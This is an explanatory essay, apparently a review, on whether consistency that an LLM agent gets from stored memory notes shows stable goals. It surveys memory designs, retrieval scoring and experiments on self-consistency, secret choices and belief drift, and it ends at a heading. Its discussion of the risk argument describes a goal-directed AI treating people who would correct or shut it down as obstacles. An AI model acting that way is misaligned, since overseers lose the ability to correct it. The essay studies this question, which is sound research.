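# Does consistency that comes from memory show that an AI system has stable goals?

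## What is consistency from memory, and what does it have to do with AI goals?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT runs on one. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it act, for instance by searching the web, editing files or sending messages, often over many steps without a person checking each one. Over the past few years, developers have increasingly given these agents a memory, which usually consists of written records. The software saves some text during one conversation and gives it to the model in a later one. An agent that reads records of its own past tends to act in line with them.

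This kind of consistency interests researchers who worry about advanced AI. A system that keeps steering toward the same outcome for months behaves as if it had a goal, and a powerful system with a lasting goal could come into conflict with people. But an agent may agree with its earlier answers only because it has just read them. It is not obvious how to tell these cases apart, or how much the difference matters.

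Suppose a user asks a coding assistant in January how often her team should release new versions of its software, and it replies that it favours slow, well-tested releases. In March she opens a new conversation and asks whether the team should release a new payment page on Friday. The assistant advises her to wait for a full round of tests and adds that it has always preferred careful releases. She may well conclude that it has held this view for two months. Whether she is right depends on what the assistant retained between the two conversations.

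### What remains when a conversation ends

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers inside it, called weights, until its predictions are good. The weights determine how the model responds to any text. Ordinary use after training does not change them, so nothing the user or the assistant wrote in January altered the assistant's weights.

The model also works from its context, which is the text it is given when it produces its next output. The context usually starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the conversation so far and any documents the software has added. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. An assistant can refer back to a remark from ten minutes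 ago because the remark is still in the context.

A session is one run of a model that starts with a fresh context, which the software discards when the session ends. The company may keep a log of the conversation, but the log has no effect on the model unless software loads it. A model is stateless when it runs with no earlier conversation and no stored records to read. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works repeatedly on the same large codebase. Without memory, it has to work out the directory layout again every Monday, and it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

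### How a memory store carries text forward

A memory store is a set of records outside the weights that software loads into the context of later sessions. An entry that the agent wrote itself is a note. Du describes how such a store works as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In the example, the assistant writes a note in January by saving a line such as "I favour slow, well-tested releases", with the date. At any time afterwards, the software may manage the note by merging it with similar ones, ranking it by importance, dropping it as out of date, or settling a contradiction between it and a newer entry. Reading happens in March, when the software searches the store for entries relevant to the user's question, finds the line about releases and places it in the context before the model starts its answer. The line then affects the answer as any other text in the context does, by making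 some continuations more probable.

As Du points out, the agent's decisions also determine what goes into the store, and the contents of the store shape later decisions, so one bad entry can distort behaviour for a long time. The assistant's answer in March will probably add another note to the store. By June the store may hold three entries in favour of slow releases, and two of them may be there only because the assistant had read the one from January.

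Memory stores differ in what they keep. Some hold saved facts, which are short statements that the software or the model has extracted from conversations. In one of Du's illustrations, a user corrects a date format three times and the store ends up with a single record of the preferred format. Other stores hold summaries, which condense a long history into a short text, and do so again as the history grows. Du warns that this process loses details, and imagines an agent that is told on the first day never to touch the live database directly, but has lost that instruction after about three rounds of summary. Searchable logs keep the records whole. In a common design, the software turns each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the records closest in meaning to the current question. Some agents have files that they edit themselves. MemGPT, an early system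 of this type, gives the model functions for adding a line to its main memory and for searching its archive, so the model's own output determines what the store keeps. Many working systems combine several of these designs.

The memory design affects what information the assistant has in March. A log would return the whole January exchange, including any reasons the assistant gave. A summary might record only that the user asked about release schedules, omitting the preference.

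Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, sort memory by where it sits. Token-level memory consists of separate units outside the model that a person can inspect, edit and delete, and a memory store is memory of this kind. Parametric memory lies in the weights, spread across them as statistical patterns, so that nobody can open the model and strike out the sentence about releases. (They add latent memory, which lies in the model's internal states while it computes.)

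### Where the agreement can come from

A formula helps to keep the possible sources apart. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write an agent's choice of action as

a ~ π_θ(a | I, o, m)

Here the action a is a random draw from the probabilities that the model assigns, θ is the weights, I is the standing instructions, o is what the agent has just observed, and m is whatever the software has retrieved from memory. In the example, o changed between January and March because the user asked a different question. The weights and instructions stayed the same, assuming the developer did not replace the model. The memory m went from empty to a line about slow releases. If the two answers agree, the agreement may come from the weights, the instructions, the retrieved line, or chance.

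Weight-borne consistency is agreement across separate stateless sessions, which can only come from the weights and the shared prompt. The assistant would show it if it had no memory and still recommended slow releases to this user in both months, and to a hundred other users who worded the question differently. Memory-borne consistency, also called borrowed coherence, is agreement between an agent's present and past behaviour that depends on its reading a record of the past. The user in the example cannot tell which kind she is seeing. A researcher with access to the store can try to find out by emptying it and asking again (a deletion test), or by replacing the note with one that favours weekly releases and checking whether the advice changes to match (a swap test).

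Du uses a similar formula with one more term, g, for the agent's active goals. In this notation, a goal is an input the model receives at each step, alongside the retrieved memory. The formula does not specify whether anything in the weights corresponds to that goal.

### Why developers want it

Developers add memory partly to get this consistency. Luo and colleagues describe the need for it as the main motivation for early work on agent memory, and they distinguish two kinds. Consistency of state means that the agent's record of its reasoning, the outside world and its own persona does not change without cause from one step to the next. Consistency of goals means that the agent does not lose sight of the overall objective while choosing steps that each look sensible on their own. They argue that agents often drift from their goals, and that memory reduces this drift by keeping an explicit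 high-level goal available. For the coding assistant, consistency of state would cover the January remark and the list of tests that have already passed, while consistency of goals would cover an entry such as "the aim is a tested payment page by June", which the assistant rereads whenever it is about to spend a day on something else.

Hu and colleagues likewise say that agent memory maintains, among other things, a coherent identity across tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, covers an even wider range of stored state, including permissions, task lists and commitments. These entries help determine what the agent may do later, so they are more like standing instructions than memories of past events.

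*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on criteria for evaluating agents, proposes that a system should keep to what it has asserted unless new information justifies a change. If the user had reported in March that customers were leaving because of slow releases, the assistant could have changed its advice and still met this standard. The paper also argues that consistency of persona and commitments depends on memory tied to a lasting structure for the self, and that current agents tend to lack such a structure across long sessions.

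### From consistent action to lasting goals

The concern about goals is older than agents with memory stores. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case before she attacks it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). Together with the version that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation, defends in MIRI's *The Problem*, it comes to roughly this:

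1. People want AI systems that can carry long and difficult tasks through to the end, and companies are trying to build them.
2. Such a system has to act consistently. Its steps must add up, and when it meets an obstacle it must change its route and keep its destination.
3. A system that does this reliably is, to all appearances, pursuing a goal.
4. If the goal lasts, anything that threatens it counts as an obstacle, including people who want to correct the system, shut it down or use the resources that it needs.
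5. Nobody knows how to give a powerful system exactly the goal that its developers intend, so a lasting goal may well be one that conflicts with human aims.

MIRI is the firmest supporter among these sources. It regards solving problems over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior", by which it means only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has human-like desires. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that will revise any plan when its opponent interferes but always plays to win.

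Grace (2021) is a more cautious supporter. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, written a year before her list of objections, she argues that inconsistent preferences are wasteful (an agent can lose money through a series of trades that it accepts one by one), and that this creates pressure toward consistency. The pressure may act on the agent, if it can revise its own preferences, on the people and training processes that produce the agent, or through competition in which consistent agents do better. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page with Grace as its primary author, concedes that the pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases.

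Grace wrote the 2021 essay in reply to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. As she reports it, Shah objects that any behaviour maximises something. A creature twitching on the ground could have a preference for exactly that series of twitches, so consistency by itself does not predict that a system will pursue anything people would recognise as a goal. She answers that a system's internal workings matter as well as its behaviour. For example, suppose two cars are parked in driveways. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other cannot agree on where to go. The cars behave identically for now, but we would expect them to behave differently later.

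In 2022, Grace herself questioned how much goal-directedness the usual pressures would produce. Goal-directedness ranges widely, from that of a thermostat to that of an ambitious person. She imagines a household robot that tidies the house reliably by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would not look for new ways to tidy or persist in strange circumstances, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. A 2025 post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity goes further, arguing that apparent goal-seeking in AI reflects its training and is not evidence of independent agency.

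The disagreement is partly about what a goal is. Here, a stable goal means a lasting disposition to steer toward the same outcome across different situations, wordings and obstacles, so repeating an opinion is not enough. If the assistant had a stable goal of careful releases, it would show when the user asked for a release script without mentioning testing, or when her manager pressed for a Friday release. An assistant that recommends slow releases whenever someone asks its opinion, and then writes a script that skips the tests, does not have that goal. The goal need not be in the weights. A disposition that depends on a file could qualify if it held up across the same range of cases.

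### Three claims about the assistant

It is harder to infer a goal from an AI system's consistent actions when the system has a memory store, because stored text can produce some of the consistency. People make at least three claims about what follows from this, and the claims need different evidence.

Consistency that comes from memory may be evidence of stable goals. If so, the user who gets the same advice in March as in January has learned something about what the assistant will do in cases the note does not mention, such as the script or the impatient manager.

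A different claim is that consistency from memory can have much the same effects as stable goals, whatever the weights are like. Suppose the assistant reads at the start of every session that releases must be well tested, and for six months it writes the missing tests, rejects untested changes and gets the launch postponed. The effect on the team is much the same as if the aim had been in the weights. The argument about conflict with human aims would then apply to the model and its memory together.

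The remaining claim is that training can turn consistency that comes from memory into goals stored in the model's weights. A developer might train the next version of the assistant on thousands of recorded sessions in which the current version read its note and then argued for slow releases. The new version might then argue for slow releases even when its memory is empty, and might also pursue them in situations that the recorded sessions didn't cover.

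Any of these could be true without the others. A note may reveal nothing about an agent's weights and still keep the agent's behavior consistent for a year. An agent that loses its preference as soon as someone clears its memory may still leave transcripts that permanently give its successor the same preference.

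## How does a stored statement make a model agree with itself?

For the January remark to affect the March answer, the software must rank it above the other stored entries, and the model must then write something different because of it. Engineers design the software and can inspect every entry it handles, but what happens inside the model is harder to observe. The few experiments that have looked closely found a strong effect, but the model does not always agree with its earlier statement.

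### From a remark to a line in the context

Hindsight is a memory system designed to help an agent keep a stable viewpoint. In *Hindsight is 20/20*, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) criticize agents with ordinary memory for giving answers that are individually plausible but inconsistent across conversations. Their system keeps a memory bank for each agent and performs three operations on it, called retain, recall and reflect.

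Retain uses a language model to extract self-contained facts from a conversation transcript, and the software records when each one happened and when somebody mentioned it. Every fact goes into one of four parts of the bank, which hold facts about the world, the agent's own actions (written in the first person), opinions, and neutral summaries of people and things. Each opinion has a text, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the time it was formed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent holds that Python is better for data science because of its libraries, with a confidence of 0.85.

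How the software sorts a remark affects what later sessions start from. It could store the coding assistant's January remark as an event, "I recommended slow releases to this user", or as a belief, "Slow releases are better because they catch faults early", with a confidence of 0.85. Later sessions would then start from that belief, though the assistant may never have given that reason. Extraction can also produce a note that is broader than the original remark, which becomes a serious problem when an agent works from its notes for months.

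Recall has to choose, because a bank may hold thousands of entries and the context has room for only a few. Many memory systems give each entry a score, typically of this form:

score = w₁ · similarity + w₂ · recency + w₃ · importance

Similarity measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current question. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks as the entry ages. Importance is a rating, often given by a language model when the software wrote the entry. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ (unrelated to the weights inside the model) set how much each part counts.

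This example scores two notes for the March question about a Friday release, using invented numbers and setting all three weights to 1. The note about slow releases is 60 days old, with a similarity of 0.80 and an importance of 0.60. If recency falls by 1% a day, its recency is 0.55, so it scores 1.95. A five-day-old note that the payment tests have moved to a new server has a similarity of 0.55, a recency of 0.95 and an importance of 0.40, so it scores 1.90. If the software loads only one entry, the assistant sees its old opinion and will probably repeat it. Had the user phrased her question a little differently, the older note's similarity might have been 0.70 and its score 1.85. The software would then have loaded the server note instead, and any agreement with the January remark would have had to come from the model's weights.

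Hindsight ranks entries more elaborately. It searches the bank four times in parallel, by meaning, by shared keywords, by links between facts, and by date. It then merges the four lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives an entry 1/(k + rank) points for each list it appears in, where k is a constant. With k at 60, a common choice, an entry that comes second in all four lists gets 4/62, or about 0.065, while an entry that tops one list and is missing from the rest gets 1/61, or about 0.016. Another neural network then reorders the merged list, and the software loads entries until it reaches a fixed text limit.

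Reflect produces the answer. The model receives the recalled entries and a profile of the agent. The profile rates the agent's scepticism, literalism and empathy on scales from 1 to 5 and sets how strongly these traits should affect its answers. Opinions formed in the process go into the bank. When later evidence supports or contradicts an opinion, the software adjusts the confidence attached to that opinion.

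Part of the stable viewpoint therefore does not come from memory. The developer chooses the profile, which would still shape the answers if somebody emptied the memory bank. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversation histories, Latimer and colleagues raised the accuracy of an open model with 20 billion weights to 83.6%, from 39% when the same model was given the whole history. This is good evidence that useful entries reach the context, but it does not show whether an agent's opinions stay stable or what would happen to them without the entries.

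### How one word changes the next answer

In the November 2026 preprint *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong measured how much a single word in the context can change a model's next answer. The study covers 22 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from four families, each with between half a billion and 72 billion weights.

Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. The questions about chess include whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. Any two questions about the same subject form two pairs, one in each order, which makes 3,600 pairs.

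Armstrong's design is a swap test inside a single conversation. In each trial, the model is instructed to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey, then asked a question about the subject. Armstrong inserts an answer where the model's own reply would go, then asks a different question about the same subject. The inserted answer is Yes in one version of the conversation and No in the other, so the two versions differ in exactly one token (the unit of text that a model processes). Any difference in the model's reply to the later question has to come from that token.

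Armstrong calls the size of the difference the coupling, written κ:

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

Here q₁ is the earlier question, a₁ is the inserted answer and q₂ is the later question. The log-odds of Yes, ℓ, is the logarithm of the probability of Yes (counting variant spellings) minus the logarithm of the probability of No. It is zero when the model gives Yes and No equal probability and positive when it gives Yes the higher probability.

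In this example, which again uses invented numbers, a model is asked whether chess is a sport and then whether chess is physically demanding. When Yes is inserted as the answer to the first question, the model gives Yes a probability of 0.60 and No 0.40 on the second, so the log-odds of Yes are ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. When No is inserted, it gives Yes 0.20 and No 0.80, so the log-odds are ln(0.20/0.80), or about −1.39. The coupling is the difference, about 1.8, which means the odds of Yes are six times higher after an inserted Yes than after an inserted No.

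The coupling can also be negative. If the later question is whether chess is mainly a hobby, an earlier Yes to "sport" might lower the probability of Yes from 0.70 to 0.40, a coupling of about −1.25. Most people would call that consistent, since they tend to think of sports and hobbies as alternatives. So the sign of the coupling shows whether one Yes makes another more likely, not whether the model agrees with itself.

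In 21 of the 22 models, the inserted answer changed the probability that the model would answer Yes to the later question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is one of the smallest, the average change was 71 points.

### One direction, used in different ways

Armstrong then looked for the answer's effect on the model's internal state. For every token, a model keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. For each question, Armstrong took the point at the answer token when the answer was Yes and subtracted the point when the answer was No. The result is the direction in which the internal state differs between the two answers.

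The more alike the directions for two questions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, including for subjects that Armstrong had set aside when choosing where in the network to measure. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models.

Averaging the directions over many questions gives one shared direction per model. To find out how much depends on it, Armstrong changed the internal state at every token, across a band of layers, according to the rule

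h ← h − ((h · u) − m) u

where h is the internal state, u is the shared direction and m is the average amount of u in ordinary Wikipedia text. The rule leaves everything else in the state alone and resets the amount along this one direction to its usual level, so the state no longer carries the difference between Yes and No along it. At most 17% of the coupling survived in any model, even when Armstrong separated the questions by how confident the model was in its answer. With all questions taken together, the highest figure for any model was 15%. Resetting a random direction instead left between 75% and 106% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to follow requests.

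The direction Armstrong found seems to carry a general leaning toward yes or no, and an earlier answer shifts that leaning. The same direction works for chess, tomatoes and politicians, so it cannot contain a view about chess in particular. Removing it also changed how some models answered single questions with no earlier answer in the context. Even with a gentler version of the intervention, which barely affected the models' ability to predict ordinary text, two of the Qwen3 models gave the same answer as before the intervention to only 60% and 66% of single questions.

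The effect of the shift on the later answer varies considerably between models. Armstrong pushed the internal state a fixed distance toward Yes and recorded which way the later answer moved. In the three base models, which have been trained only to predict text, the answer moved toward No for 0% to 21% of questions. In their instruction-tuned counterparts, the figure was 14% to 49%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models, it was 96%.

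The couplings show the same variation. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so an earlier Yes usually made a later Yes less likely. Competing questions, like those about sports and hobbies, could explain some of this, but they cannot explain what happened when Armstrong changed the system prompt and kept the weights, questions and inserted answers the same. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was told to answer as a survey respondent, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling. When it was told to act as a helpful assistant, 81% did. If notes in a memory store work in a similar way, the same note could make an agent more likely to repeat its past answers under one developer's instructions and less likely under another's.

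Armstrong acknowledges the study's limits. The inserted answers were not the models' own, every answer was yes or no, and only three base models had instruction-tuned counterparts for comparison.

### Asking the same question again

Consistency that comes from memory usually means repeating an answer to much the same question, which Armstrong's pairs do not cover. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question twice and varied whether it could see its earlier answer (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*). Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities.

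After the model answered, the researchers asked the question again and included advice supposedly from another language model. They had invented the adviser, its recommendation, and its stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it, or contained no recommendation. In half of the trials, the first answer was visible in the context. In the other half, the researchers replaced it with "xx", which is a very small-scale deletion test.

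The model's final answer differed from its first answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden, and in 13.1% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call such a difference a change of mind, although a model that cannot see its first answer is just answering the question again.

When the model could see its first answer, it never switched if the advice agreed or was missing. With contrary advice, it switched 39.2% of the time, against 85.0% when its first answer was hidden. The other figures imply that with no advice and no visible answer, it switched only about 12% of the time, so most of its consistency in that case came from the weights and the question. Seeing its first answer made the biggest difference when the advice contradicted that answer.

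Holding a position under pressure is one thing we would look for in a stable goal. Here, a few words in the context were enough to produce it, at least in Gemma. OpenAI's GPT-4o also changed its answer less often overall when its first answer was visible, but seeing that answer made little difference after contrary advice. It then switched in 87.9% of trials with its answer hidden and 83.8% with it visible. Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's o1-preview behaved more like the smaller Gemma.

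Seeing its own answer also made Gemma more confident. The researchers calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the model's initial confidence and the advice. When Gemma received no advice and could not see its answer, its confidence matched that calculation almost exactly. When it could see its answer, its confidence was about 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave it no new information.

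### Is the model just copying?

The obvious explanation is that the model copies its earlier answer from the context. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking the model which of two two-digit numbers is even. They chose this easier task so that the model would almost always be right. In a condition called Answer Wrong, they replaced the model's first answer with the incorrect one and presented it as the model's own.

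The researchers measured how often the final answer differed from the displayed answer. It differed in 74.5% of trials when the displayed answer was wrong, and in 8.8% when it was the model's real answer. Both figures are averages over trials with agreeing, contrary and missing advice. In the Answer Wrong condition, a "change" means that the model gave the correct answer despite a false record, not that it abandoned something it had said.

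The researchers conclude that the model's answer depends on the question as well as the displayed answer, and that simple copying does not explain why the model sticks to its earlier choices. The experiment does rule out the crudest copying, in which the model ignores the question, but it does not show that a false record has no influence. In about a quarter of the trials, the model's final answer was wrong on a task it otherwise hardly ever gets wrong. Some of those errors may be due to the advice, and the combined figure cannot separate its effect from that of the false record.

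This task also differs from the user's question about releases in having a correct answer, which the weights can supply with near certainty. If an assistant's weights favour slow releases only slightly, they will do little to correct a false note that it has always preferred weekly ones. We should therefore expect the note to have more influence than a wrong answer about even numbers, though nobody has run that experiment in this form.

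Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model favours text in its context over knowledge in its weights. They made up 400 cities with latitudes and put the whole list in the context, so that the facts were in the same place as the model's earlier answer. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2%) than when it could not (33.2%).

The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the displayed answer came from a different language model. The final answer then differed from that answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency rather than a tendency to stick with any answer the model is shown. But they also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which they had not done for its own answer. The model may have given the answer less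 weight because its source was in doubt. Either way, the label on a record affects how much it influences the model. This could matter for a system like Hindsight, which writes the agent's own actions in the first person.

### Agents that repeat their own past work

Records can also carry over from one task to another. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that reuse records in this way. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans a path for a self-driving car, and the third identifies types of attack in network traffic. Most of the experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. After each task, the software can store the task and what the agent did. When a new task arrives, it finds the most similar stored tasks, between one and four depending on the agent, and places them in the context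 as worked examples.

Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, which they call experience-following. This correlation alone is weak evidence that memory affects the output, because similar tasks call for similar outputs whether or not the agent has read anything. Their tests on the driving agent showed that the contents of the records did affect what it did. When they reran the agent with the same retrieved examples, but with the correct path in place of the one the agent had produced, its performance differed from the original run straight away. When they added random errors to the agent's starting examples in another run, performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

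This also explains how errors spread. Suppose that the driving agent plans a path that runs slightly too close to the kerb, and the software stores it. At a similar bend, the software retrieves that path as an example, and the agent plans another one that is too close to the kerb. If the software stores this path too, the next similar bend has two bad examples to draw on. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for what to store:

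| Policy | Hospital records (accuracy) | Driving (success rate) | Network attacks (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting examples and add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store tasks that an automatic check approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store tasks whose output is correct, or close to it | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On two of the three tasks, an agent that stored everything did worse than one that learned nothing new, and on the third it did no better. Deleting records after they had led to poor results on later tasks helped further, but only if the check on those results was reliable. With the strict check, deletion raised the network agent's score from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the automatic check, which relied on a language model's judgment, it lowered the same agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%. In the July 2026 version of their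 paper, Xiong and colleagues (2026) stress that the results of later tasks can serve as free labels for the quality of stored records.

A mistake in its records can make a driving agent keep too close to the kerb on every similar bend, which looks like a preference for driving there. In these experiments the researchers could catch such mistakes by comparing the agent's output with a correct answer, but most preferences have no correct answer. If the coding assistant's January remark was a fluke of sampling, and the software stores every later answer that follows it, no step in the process will identify the remark as an error.

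Experience-following has exceptions. Some stored records closely matched the new task but still led to quite different outputs, which Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. A model may therefore not follow a record even when its similarity score is high enough for it to be retrieved.

### The gap between these experiments and a memory store

All three sets of experiments change a record and observe what the model does next, so they are better evidence than transcripts of an agent being consistent. But they test a narrow range of behavior. The experiments by Armstrong and by Kumaran and colleagues stayed within single conversations and tested small judgments with one-word answers. Xiong and colleagues carried records across many separate tasks, but the records contained solutions to problems, not opinions or aims, and the software supplied them as examples for the agent to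 imitate. The models were open-weight or came from OpenAI's 2024 range, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026. The experiments also don't show whether a model had settled on its answer before the answer appeared in the text. Experiments in which a model has to make a secret choice examine that question.

Direct tests of a preference across sessions would not be hard to design. A researcher could run the deletion and swap tests on a note the assistant wrote in an earlier session, and add a version that credits the note to a different assistant. Some questions would need to cover topics the note does not mention, such as a request for a release script. The answers to these may be surprising, because in Armstrong's results an earlier answer often moved the answer to a related question in the opposite direction.

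## Does a model hold a choice before the choice is written down?

When the coding assistant said in January that it favoured slow releases, it may have been reporting a preference it already had, or the statement may have created the preference, which the note then preserved. Several research groups have tested a simple version of this question by telling a model to choose something in secret and asking about the choice later.

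### Why the reply "DONE" hides nothing

Suppose a user shows the assistant ten numbered options and asks it to choose one secretly and reply only with DONE. A person could be thinking of option 3 in one game and option 8 in the next and say "done" both times, but a language model on its own cannot.

The model's internal state depends only on its weights and its context, so it is the same in two games whose text is identical up to and including DONE. Software often saves intermediate results for earlier tokens, but those results depend on the same text. Randomness enters only when the software picks a token, which then becomes part of the text. If that token is DONE in both games, nothing is left that could make the secret option 3 in one and option 8 in the other.

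The state after DONE could still make the model favour the same option in every game, much as many people asked for a number from one to ten say seven. That would be a general tendency of the model. A choice specific to one game has to be able to differ between games, so it can't be held in a state that is the same in all of them.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, suggests a way to see this. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. Someone could play the game many times at temperature zero and raise the temperature only for the answer to the last question, "which number did you choose?", so that every game is identical until that answer. If the answers include 3, 7 and 8, the differences must have arisen while the model was answering.

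### What happens when the choice is in the text

Shkolnikov ran a game of this kind on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The experimental software itself wrote DONE and the answers to the five yes/no questions that followed, so the transcript was the same every time. At six points, the software copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which option it had chosen.

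The answers varied across the ten options. In another version of the game, the system prompt contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to index 8. In a separate test, the models had to give the number itself instead of its position in the list, and both gave the right number in all 160 cases.

A third version is the closest to a memory store. Shkolnikov let the software sample a choice from the model's probabilities and add it to the conversation history. When the model later had to say what it had chosen, it favoured the recorded option in about 99% of the copies. Yet that option was partly due to chance, since another draw could have produced a different one. If the January remark about slow releases came from a similar draw, the user in March would see just as much agreement.

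These results come from two mid-sized models, and every condition used the same ten options and the same target. The task is also easy, because the model only has to find a stated choice and repeat it. These limits do not affect the argument from identical transcripts, which applies to any model whose text determines its state.

### Deferred commitment and invented reasons

Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. The model may not settle on anything until it makes the report. The question "which option did you choose?" is new text, and the model computes a new state from it before answering.

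People can make the same error about a model's reasons. Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. When a sampled choice was already in the history, the explanations fitted that choice, whichever option it was. In a control condition, the system prompt stated a choice and a reason for it (that index 8 is an even-numbered option), and the models repeated that reason. So a model can report a reason from its context or produce an explanation for a choice it made without a reason, and the two may look alike to a user.

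This matters for memory systems that store reasons with opinions, as Hindsight does. If the assistant explained in January that slow releases catch faults early, it may have done so because its preference for slow releases was already written down. A later session would then read both, and the reason would appear to support the preference.

### The same drift, read as unstable belief

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) interpreted a similar result differently in an earlier study, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. They used a version of twenty questions to test whether models keep to an unstated goal. One model received a list of ten numbers, or ten familiar things such as animals, and had to choose one in secret. A second model asked yes/no questions to identify it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation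 and, in the copy, asked the first model for its target's position in the list, so the answer never entered the main game.

The drift rate is the number of times the named target changed, divided by the number of turns. In the number game, it was 17% for Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek-v3.1, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the targets were familiar things, Claude's rate fell to 12% and GPT-4o's to 23%. For every model with a reported figure, the target changed at least once in at least 94% of games.

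The models' public answers could still look consistent. The researchers used a language model as a judge, and it detected no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers in either game. In the paper's example, a model's target changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, but all its answers are true of both animals.

Luo, Xu and colleagues treat the model's answer in the copied conversation as a measurement of its internal belief, and conclude that the belief drifts. Shkolnikov objects that the answer shows only what the model favours after reading the question, and that there may have been no earlier belief to drift. In Shkolnikov's games, answers drifted similarly when nobody had stated a choice, and the drift fell to essentially zero when the system prompt stated one. The wording of the question also matters. The twenty-questions study told models to ignore all other instructions when a special user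 asked for the target. Shkolnikov found that this kind of framing changed the answers mainly in games with no stated choice.

The drop to zero doesn't settle which reading is right, because the earlier study also found that models kept their target when it was in the context. The argument from identical transcripts doesn't fully settle it either. Most of the models in the twenty-questions study ran at temperature zero with a particular list of numbers, so a model might have had a favourite that depended on the list, and the researchers could call that a belief. The drift does show that any such favourite was too weak to last through a few more lines of conversation, and the two papers agree on this.

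Luo, Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the drift by training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 1,009 example games. One form of training penalised the model whenever its probabilities over the ten options moved away from those it gave at the first check. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the judge still found a contradiction in every game, as it had before training. The model had learned to give a steadier answer when asked about its target, without becoming more consistent in its replies to the other player.

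### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tell a model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10, then ask a single question, such as "Is it 4?", without asking it to name the number. They ask about each of the ten numbers in separate conversations, with 200 trials per number.

If the model really chooses a number x before the question arrives, and answers honestly, it says yes to the number i exactly when x = i. The probability of a yes to i is therefore the probability that the model chose i, and the ten probabilities must add up to 1:

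P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For example, a model that silently picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 6 in the other 40% should answer yes to "Is it 7?" 60% of the time, yes to "Is it 6?" 40% of the time, and no to any other number.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered no to nearly every number, although they had just agreed to think of one. A likely reason is that most guesses are wrong, so "no" is the more probable reply to a guess. When models answered yes, it was mostly to 7.

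A few models had sums close to 1, including one version of GPT-4o, which scored 1.085 with ten numbers. But that version's sum changed with the range. It was 2.18 when the model had to think of a number from 1 to 3, and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. A model that had chosen a number would score 1 each time, so the 1.085 looks like a coincidence. Even a sum of exactly 1 would not prove that a model had made a choice in that conversation, because a model that always said yes to 7 and no to the rest would also score 1.

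In a longer game, the researchers told GPT-4o to think of an object and asked up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. GPT-4o finished without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to 21% when they named the object at every step, and to 27.5% when they also supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and so on. Huang and colleagues think the improvement confirms that the main problem is the missing internal choice. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in most games when it was given both the object and the rankings, so the missing choice explains only part of the failure. An agent may repeat a recorded choice almost perfectly, as in Shkolnikov's experiments, and still fail to act on it over hundreds of steps.

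### A proof, and a way to test for a secret

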